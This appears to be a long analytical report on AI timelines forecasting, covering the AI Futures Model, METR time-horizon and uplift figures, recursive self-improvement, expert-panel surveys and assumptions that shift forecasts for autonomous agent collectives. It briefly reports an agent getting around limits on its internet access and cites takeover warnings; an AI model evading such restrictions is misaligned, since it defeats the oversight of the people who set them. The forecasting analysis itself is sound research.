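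The AI Futures Project uses a toy model to defend the idea that each doubling of an AI's time horizon takes less time than the one before. In the model, a person's performance rises linearly with time spent. Suppose a person gains one point an hour, while an AI starts eight points ahead and gains half a point an hour. The person catches up after 8 / (1 − 0.5) = 16 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI's rate rises to 0.75, the horizon is 32 hours, and at 0.875 it is 64. Each doubling needs half as much improvement in the AI's rate as the one before. At a rate of 1, the AI stays eight points ahead and the person never catches up, so the horizon is infinite even though the AI's abilities are still quite ordinary.

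An infinite horizon is possible in a narrow sense, but growth can't keep accelerating forever. Under the 20% rule, ten doublings would take a 16-hour horizon to about eight working years, and the next doubling would have to happen within 13 days. After 20 doublings, the next would have to take less than a day and a half, which is less time than companies need to train a model. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

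*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern hyperbolic growth, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In finite systems, shortages and other frictions usually bend such a curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research. The 20-month figure is therefore not a forecast of an end point, though the first few doublings could still follow the formula closely.

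### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model simulates the loop in stages. AI first automates coding, then research taste, and finally improves itself with little human help. A leading company reaches the first milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. It reaches a later one, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

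*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. It traces the idea to Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI, whose median date was 2050.

The first version of the model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute AC requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about how much successive doublings should shrink. Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other inputs in August 2026, AI companies' revenue and their favourite, coding uplift.

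A simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The doubling applies to uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all:

months to AC = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21

This puts AC in May 2028. The result is sensitive to the starting uplift. METR's study of AI-assisted programmers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks that people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, which would make the figure too low. Starting from 1.2 moves AC to spring 2029. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April, and their surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, corrected for Mythos Preview being unusually strong. With those values, AC arrives around May 2027.

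All three inputs gave similar dates for AC, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the inputs only set how much effective compute AC needs. The rest of the model is the same for all three, so the agreement is no evidence about how fast AI would progress after AC.

The authors' medians for AC moved earlier in both updates:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
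| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Not given |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Not given |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change mainly to METR's new task set and strong results from new models. These led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5 months. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought AC needed from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so roughly a third of his revision may have come from lowering this requirement.

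The medians also don't show how unsure the authors were. In August, Lifland's 10th percentile for AC was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070. Kokotajlo's were January 2027 and April 2030.

### The November revision

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts much more than either update. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculate from it that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. This estimate also puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whose benchmarks had so far been reached later than predicted.

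An AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 requires employees to become far more than 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on chips. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour productivity, the exponent is ln(1.2) / ln(1.6) = 0.39. Researchers would then have to be about four times as productive for an acceleration of 1.7.

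Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
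| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The extrapolations of research taste, automation levels and self-reported uplift leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they are conservative in that respect. But self-reports are probably too high. Much of the data behind the table also comes from one company, Anthropic, and the agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than it looks if most of them depend on the same unusual year there.

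The February date is the hardest to defend. To get it, the authors ran the old model many times, threw away every run that didn't match 1.7x and took the median of the rest. This treats 1.7x as certain, although METR's range for the total acceleration allows values from about 1.2x to more than 2x. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, which implies slower growth than in most of the surviving runs, the date moved later.

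A rough calculation shows what the 4% does if one takes it seriously. Suppose a report like METR's had a 60% chance of appearing if the acceleration really was 1.7x or more, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. Starting from 4%, the chance of the large acceleration rises to:

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

But the 4% came from a model that its creators now suspect was wrong, so it shouldn't count for too much either. They looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Others had also expected less. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

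All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance slightly below 50%. This lower estimate seems to fit the evidence better, because the methods that don't filter on a single uncertain number mostly give the second half of 2027 or later, and small errors in any of them would push SAR into 2028.

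### How SAR relates to an autonomous collective

If SAR arrives, autonomous collectives should be possible in AI research by about that date, and perhaps earlier. To do without human researchers, a company would need many AIs that can plan, run and check projects lasting months.

Autonomous collectives could come long before AI can replace Anthropic's best researchers. Cursor's agents rebuilt SQLite from a manual without having to decide which scientific questions were worth asking. A group that completes well-specified projects like this for months would meet the definition of an autonomous collective.

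SAR could also arrive without companies using collectives. It is defined by which of two workforces a company would rather have, and a company may sensibly keep both. It could have AIs that outperform its researchers and still require a person to approve each experiment, for safety or because the combination works better. And SAR covers only AI research. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for AIs that beat top experts at virtually all cognitive work, and gives it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028.

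AC is a poorer guide than SAR to when agents might work as autonomous collectives, because people could hand over all coding in thousands of short tasks and still direct the whole project. The present acceleration doesn't require collectives either. AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, which ETV Bharat reproduces.

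### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and chips. They reduce the loop to three links and multiply their strengths:

loop strength = return to research × effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms

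Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. If the elasticities multiplied together come to more than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if they come to less than 1, progress slows unless the company keeps adding resources.

For the return to research, they compare growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. For the last link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and get 6.5, which means tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. The middle link must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

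The middle link matters most. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear uplift in February 2025. Anthropic's leading public model then gained 16 points, and staff reported a fourfold uplift. If uplift grew at a constant rate, it rose 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Total research effort also rises by less than people's productivity, because effort includes experiments.

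Their conclusion is less secure than this makes it sound. They also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would raise the first link from 1 to 2.1. Greenblatt's estimate of labour uplift, on the other hand, was about 1.6 when Anthropic's staff reported 4. Putting these alternatives into the formula gives the following loop strengths:

| Uplift over 16 index points | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 10x a year |
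| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6x | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 4x | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds 1. The loop in the top left corner would need to be about five times as strong. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, so this is at the low end of his range. Much of his disagreement with the AI Futures Project may therefore depend on how much one believes engineers' reports of their own productivity.

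Newer reports don't settle whether uplift grows fast enough per index point to pass the threshold. Uplift among Anthropic's staff rose from 4 in April to about 12 in October. That is growth of 8% per point if its models gained 15 index points in those months, but 17%, which is above the threshold, if they gained only seven.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. In this model, if people and chips keep growing steadily, a loop strength of 0.56 eventually makes algorithms improve at least 1 / (1 − 0.56) = 2.3 times as fast as they would with no loop. Anthropic could therefore double its pace without being close to a runaway process. In a METR (2026) note, two of the researchers behind the model add that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming.

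Acceleration may also come in spurts. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost halves, and then progress stalls until AI gets better at the other stage too. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could accelerate first in a narrow set of easily checked skills, such as optimising code. There is some sign of this already in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. A narrow acceleration would produce groups of agents that can rewrite almost any program but still need people to tell them what is worth building.

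### Davidson's toy model

Tom Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips.

Whether it holds depends on r, the return to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses r as a central parameter in an earlier and fuller model. Once AIs do all the research, better software means more research from the same chips. If extra researchers working in parallel don't get in each other's way, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

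When r is 1, the pace stays constant. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the one before, almost the same as in the 20-month example. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% more time, so progress keeps slowing. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates of much the same quantity for their first link, and these range from 1, exactly the value at which the pace stays constant, to 2.1.

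Even with a high r, the speed-up eventually ends. The fuller model includes diminishing returns to parallel work and a limit on how efficient software can become. The date "some time in 2027" follows only if AI can already do nearly all the research and r stays above 1. We don't know whether either condition holds, so the toy model adds little to the case for 2027 beyond showing how fast things would go if both did.

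### Chips, costs and experiments

Todd estimates that all the computing power in the world could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. A collective of a thousand such agents would use a hundred-thousandth of that. A shortage of chips therefore won't prevent the first collectives, but it could mean that not every company can have one.

The strain would appear first in prices. When Todd wrote, one of Nvidia's H100 chips rented for about $2 an hour and could run around ten GPT-5-level workers, at 20 cents an hour each. Rents had fallen by about 30% a year for a long time, but had just risen by 30% in four months. Todd thinks AI workers as good as people could push the price towards $50 an hour, since companies would pay up to what the work is worth.

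The best agents cost far more to run than 20 cents an hour. In a chart that Willison describes, the daily cost of the median OpenAI researcher's agents rose from almost nothing in February to $2,400 by October 2026. Ord has argued that the hourly cost of some models is already close to that of a person, because each increase in the length of the tasks they can complete has needed disproportionately more computation. If that continues, the first working collective could appear some time before one that is worth paying for.

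The cost gap between collectives and people would probably not last long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a collective that cost ten times as much as the people it replaced would match their cost after about 20 months (log₄ 10 = 1.66 years). Some projects have no such gap, such as the port of Bun, which cost less than a fifth of what the human labour would have cost.

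Experiments are harder to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Agents can propose experiments quickly, but they have to wait for chips to run them. Running the agents also requires some of the same chips. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

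How much this matters depends on what the agents are good at. Once the chips are busy, agents gain nothing by writing experiment code faster, but they can still learn more from each experiment by choosing better ones. This is why the AI Futures Model has a separate stage for research taste. An August update made software improvements take effect only after a training run, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs.

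The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks serious enough to stop further progress. That counts against the idea that the need to run experiments is already holding up all progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR was able to investigate, and a bottleneck that doesn't limit progress at twice the old pace might do so at five times that pace.

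### Slow adoption and deliberate pauses

In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Firms like these won't hand a months-long project to a group of agents in the first year that agents can handle one.

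This would hardly delay collectives inside AI companies, whose researchers adopt new agents within weeks. It would affect them indirectly, through the revenue and investment that pay for chips. Local opposition to data centres can also affect them indirectly. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures in the same paper.

AI companies can also slow down on purpose, which the AI Futures forecasts exclude. The August dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A pause would therefore not prove the dates wrong.

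OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI development in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer.

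None of this has stopped new models for long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, but the release alone doesn't show whether the September pause is over, since the model may have finished training before the pause began. New internal models kept appearing at Anthropic between July and October, throughout its own pause.

A two-week pause would barely move the dates. Even if it stopped all progress, it would delay the trend by only an eighth of a doubling, assuming a four-month doubling time. To push a 2027 date back to 2028, the leading companies would have to stop for months at roughly the same time, or those that kept working would move ahead. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump didn't, The Indian Express reports.

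Anthropic has also set itself a threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by then. In August, Anthropic said it hadn't reached the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has, based on her reading of the November report. Anthropic must have the safeguards in place at the threshold but doesn't have to stop, so crossing it would slow the company down only if they weren't ready.

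## Surveys, prediction platforms and the reasons forecasts differ

Published forecasts of advanced AI range from 2027, when the AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably be able to take over AI research, to about 2050, when the median expert on a large panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI). Much of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different events. The panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every desk job, while the AI Futures Project's milestone covers only AI research. Forecasters also disagree about how fast time horizons will grow and how much harder real projects are than test tasks.

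### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the eighth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments, and a large group from the general public. This round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so no respondent had seen METR's November report on Anthropic.

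| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year a model reaches 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |

For the AGI question, panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance at 80%, and the median year of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100.

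Including the other 20% moves the date later. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two gives about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

Forecasts of what a panel will agree on are easy to mistake for forecasts of what will happen. In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they think rapid progress is very unlikely. The institute first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, then corrected its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing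 LEAP*.

A median also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert whose median is 2050 may therefore still give the 2030s a substantial chance.

### Two answers that don't fit together

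The panel's two answers about time horizons imply very different rates of growth. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching the experts' 3.4 hours by the end of the year would take 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is the same rate as METR's old trend since 2019.

Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 also takes 1.2 doublings, but over four years. The experts' medians imply a doubling every 39 months after 2026, and the superforecasters' imply one every 20 months. Either the forecasters expected growth to slow dramatically or, more likely, many of them answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

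The later dates already look too late. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours in March 2026, which is 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. A model would have reached eight hours around the end of August if horizons double every four months, or would reach it around January 2027 if they double every seven. GPT-6 Astra may have reached it in September. If the working week reported for Astra is its 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be about eight hours on METR's average curve.

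Going from an eight-hour horizon to a work-month takes 4.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that adds about a year and a half to the panel's dates, moving the superforecasters' from 2028 to mid-2030 and the experts' from 2030 to mid-2032.

### The closest question to a collective

None of these questions is about groups of agents. The horizon questions use METR's tasks, which a single agent does. AGI as the panel defines it is much further off than the forecast event, because a collective that could run software projects for months might still be useless for legal work.

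The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review run by investors, comes closer to the forecast event. One of its predictions for the year to 2027 is that an "autonomous AI team" will set its own agenda and beat human-led model research, given equal time and compute. This is stricter than the forecast event because the team must beat people, whereas a group could finish a month-long project alone and still do worse than they would. It is looser because it sets no minimum length, so a team could win a contest that lasted a weekend. The report gives no probability for the prediction. Of the ten predictions in the previous year's edition, two came true, five partly did and three failed.

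In an earlier pilot survey, which METR (2025) conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute and reported in August, eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions, and how that would affect society. With 18 participants, the survey is more useful for finding where forecasters disagree than for setting a date.

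### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. METR published its result for Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the panel's survey closed. The model's time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of 2026, more than seven months away, and was 18 minutes short of the experts' median. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar point about its fourth round in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, writing that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

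Mathematics may provide another example. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. According to Mother Jones, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed in November 2026 to have used Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof holds, it came 14 years before the deadline. Most people who expected a solution as early as 2026 would have given a higher chance for 2040, although one outcome doesn't show that the 60% forecast was wrong.

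Forecasting has also become a test for AI. The fifth round asked when AI would beat superforecasters, and Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary was much more bullish than the full report. By July, the institute had announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) adds that agents held five of the top ten places in the summer tournament on Metaculus, a prediction platform. Its author, who works with a company that builds such agents, compares these results to exhibition matches.

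The best-known error in a long-range forecast was also an underestimate of the speed of progress. A comment on the grading post by Lifland and Kokotajlo quotes a retrospective on Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power they would get per dollar. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, based mainly on one paper about an early image-recognition system, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

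Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel slightly raised their average predictions of how important AI would be by 2040. On a scale where 8 is "technology of the century" and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been less stable. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its benchmarks. At the end of December 2025, the project moved its dates later, and Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than the scenario and that he now expected "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The updated model put superintelligence in 2034. Eleven months later, the project's forecast for SAR was back to 2027. A forecast that moves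 this far within a year probably depends too much on the latest result.

So the panel's benchmark dates should be moved earlier, but its AGI date may not need the same correction. Most benchmarks test skills that software can score, and AI companies can train directly for those skills. A panel could badly underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that AI will take decades to match strong professionals in every occupation.

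### Positions after METR's report

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, has taken one of the most alarmed positions. thezvi reports that he thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mother Jones quotes him as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that a disaster six months from now kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, though he gives no percentage there. An AI takeover within a year would presumably require agents that can pursue long projects without people, so his view also implies an early date for collectives.

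Ajeya Cotra of METR says some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She seems to mean a simple extrapolation, because she also agrees that what the debate most urgently needs is far more and better concrete evidence. Mother Jones notes that she and Christiano are married and that the AI safety community is small, so its members' forecasts are not fully independent. Even in that community, most people expect the extreme risks to be years away.

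Lifland's own median for SAR was about 2030 until METR's report and is now 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 slightly below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. But he would be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed down, which suggests a median sometime in 2028. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to have a model that can do AI research by March 2028.

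Some forecasts made earlier in 2026 give later dates. Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's time-horizon paper, built a simpler, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model, which METR published in February. It predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. A commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a median of early 2031 for full automation and a 25th percentile of mid-2028, but said their views weren't very stable on reflection.

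The sceptics mostly criticise other people's dates without offering their own. Naam accepts that exponential growth can close a large gap, since even a hundredfold gap takes only about seven doublings. He mainly objects that performance on real work isn't doubling that fast. Marcus argued in May that testing agents on jobs of a day or two biases the results in their favour, because a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. Neither objection rules out autonomous collectives, but both make a 2027 date less likely.

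OpenAI's November figures, which showed its models improving only slightly faster than before, gave the sceptics better evidence than they had until then.

### How far each assumption moves the date

The table starts from a single agent's time horizon, the length of METR task it completes half the time. If that horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a work-month in spring 2027. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

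| Assumption | Change | Effect on the spring 2027 date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 80% | 9 to 10 months later |
| Success rate | 99%, with a constant hazard | About 2 years later |
| Doubling time | Seven months | 10 months later |
| Feedback | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | 3 months earlier |
| Real work | Ten times harder than the tests | 13 months later |
| Real work | 33 times harder than the tests | 20 months later |
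| Group | Retries, and a checker that catches 90% of failures | 13 months earlier |
| Deliberate slowdown | All progress stops for a year | 12 months later |

The table leaves out the choice of event because it changes what the date is for, but this choice can matter more than anything else. In the same survey, the panel's experts expect eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030 and AGI around 2050, 20 years later. In August, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, and Lifland and colleagues report that he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, about a year later. thezvi lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including the point after which human decisions no longer matter and the point at which AIs are visibly in charge.

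The panel's definition of AGI also requires the system to be on sale, while SAR only has to exist inside a company. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one of its internal models in July 2026 and still hadn't released it when METR published its report in November. A delay like this adds at least several months to any forecast that requires a public product.

Marcus demands the highest success rate. He has the better argument for unsupervised projects, unless the group of agents can recognise its own failures.

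Kokotajlo and Lifland use doubling times close to four months. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow, but its author's median forecast is still three years to AGI, so someone can expect a slowdown and still expect AGI soon.

Feedback from AI research looks like a minor factor in the table because a work-month is only a few doublings away, and its effect grows with the number of doublings. Reaching an 80% horizon of a working year, which is roughly what Kokotajlo now thinks AC requires, takes 9.3 doublings from March 2026. If every doubling takes four months, a model gets there in spring 2029. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, it gets there in September 2027, and if each takes 20% more, in autumn 2033.

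Kwa found the same problem in the AI Futures Model. He explains, in a passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces, that changing the one parameter for whether doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder can move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter well, and he prefers more direct measures such as uplift.

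People disagree about feedback along roughly the same lines as they disagree about the date. The AI Futures Project and Cotra think feedback could soon become very strong, while Naam and the economists around Cunningham think it is still too weak to sustain itself. METR's report supports the first view, and OpenAI's data supports the second.

Naam's main argument rests on the gap between tests and real work, and the multiple of 33 comes from him. He also estimates that the original *AI 2027* forecast overstates the length of real tasks agents can do by a factor of more than 100. Correcting for this would delay the forecast by about 27 months if that length doubles every four months.

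The figure of 13 months for a group comes from the earlier calculation with 100 subtasks, in which a group with such a checker had a 47% chance of completing a work-month project. A single agent without a checker would need a horizon of nearly a work-month to do as well. Vanzyl would expect an even larger gain from good organisation, while the coding experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that the gain could be close to zero.

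Deliberate slowdowns directly delay the date. The AI Futures Project leaves them out of its forecast, and Mowshowitz treats them separately. The panel's members gave only years, so they had to allow for regulation and pauses themselves. Part of the difference between the forecasts may therefore come from how they account for politics. The Forecasting Research Institute has started to ask about this too. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round in which panelists predicted when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

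### From 2027 to the 2030s

Turning a 2027 forecast into one for the 2030s takes a combination of changes, so each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. From the third row on, the starting point is Naam's figure for real research tasks at OpenAI, which is 16 minutes at 80% success in October 2026.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | A work-month arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
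| None: METR's tasks at 50% success | 3.4 | 4 | Spring 2027 |
| Require 80% success | 5.75 | 4 | Early 2028 |
| Use real tasks at OpenAI | 9.3 | 4 | Late 2029 |
| Return to the old doubling time | 9.3 | 7 | Spring 2032 |
| Stop all progress for a year | 9.3 | 7 | Spring 2033 |

No single change in the table moves the forecast into the 2030s. The most important combination, measuring agents on real work and assuming slower doubling, does so even at 50% success. In October, agents at OpenAI had a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours on real tasks. Reaching a work-month would take 6.2 more doublings, which at seven months each gives mid-2030. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds almost two years.

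Feedback can remove most of this delay. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the spring 2032 date becomes spring 2029. With a first doubling of four months, the late 2029 date becomes spring 2028. Someone can therefore accept Naam's account of the present level of real work and still expect collectives before 2030.

The dates are also earlier for a group with good checks. If such a group needs 3.4 fewer doublings, as in the earlier calculation, the spring 2032 date moves to spring 2030.

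Naam's strongest claim is about growth. Rough curves drawn through OpenAI's published rates put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling time of 23 months. If that continued, the horizon would not reach a work-month until late 2044. Two noisy points are far too few to support that date, especially since the mix of tasks changed between them. But they show how someone looking at the same agents as the AI Futures Project could forecast the 2040s.

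### Disagreements that data could settle

The growth of the 80% horizon on real work should become clear within a year, if OpenAI keeps publishing with the same method. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the competing rates predict very different values for October 2027:

| Doubling time on real work | 80% horizon in October 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| 4 months | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 7 months | 52 minutes |
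| 23 months | 23 minutes |

A result near two hours would remove much of the case for the 2030s, while one near 23 minutes would make a 2027 or 2028 date hard to defend. The average should cover several months, because a change in what researchers delegate could easily shift a single month's figure by more than the difference between the two lower rows.

Evidence on feedback may come sooner. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said on 5 November that the company planned to publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. If Anthropic includes the data it removed from METR's report, outsiders could check whether spending explains more of the speed-up than METR thought. Similar data from another company would help even more.

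Some bold predictions will also soon reach their deadlines. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to test, and argues that it is unlikely to come true. Christiano's warning is harder to test, because a year without a disaster is compatible with a "reasonable chance" of one.

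Other disagreements would remain no matter how much data forecasters had. More measurements can't show which time horizon corresponds to AC, since Lifland and colleagues aren't sure that any finite horizon does. Whether AGI exists will depend on how panelists interpret "every occupation". A 167-hour project may be one that takes 167 hours for an expert who knows the code, or one that takes a newcomer that long. This difference can move a forecast date by 13 months at the fast doubling rate and by almost two years at the old one.

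Forecasters could remove much of this confusion by agreeing on terms before they give a date. A survey question about collectives would have to specify a type of project that skilled people have been timed on, a limit on how often a person may step in, and a required success rate. It would also have to specify a test, hidden from the agents, for checking the result.
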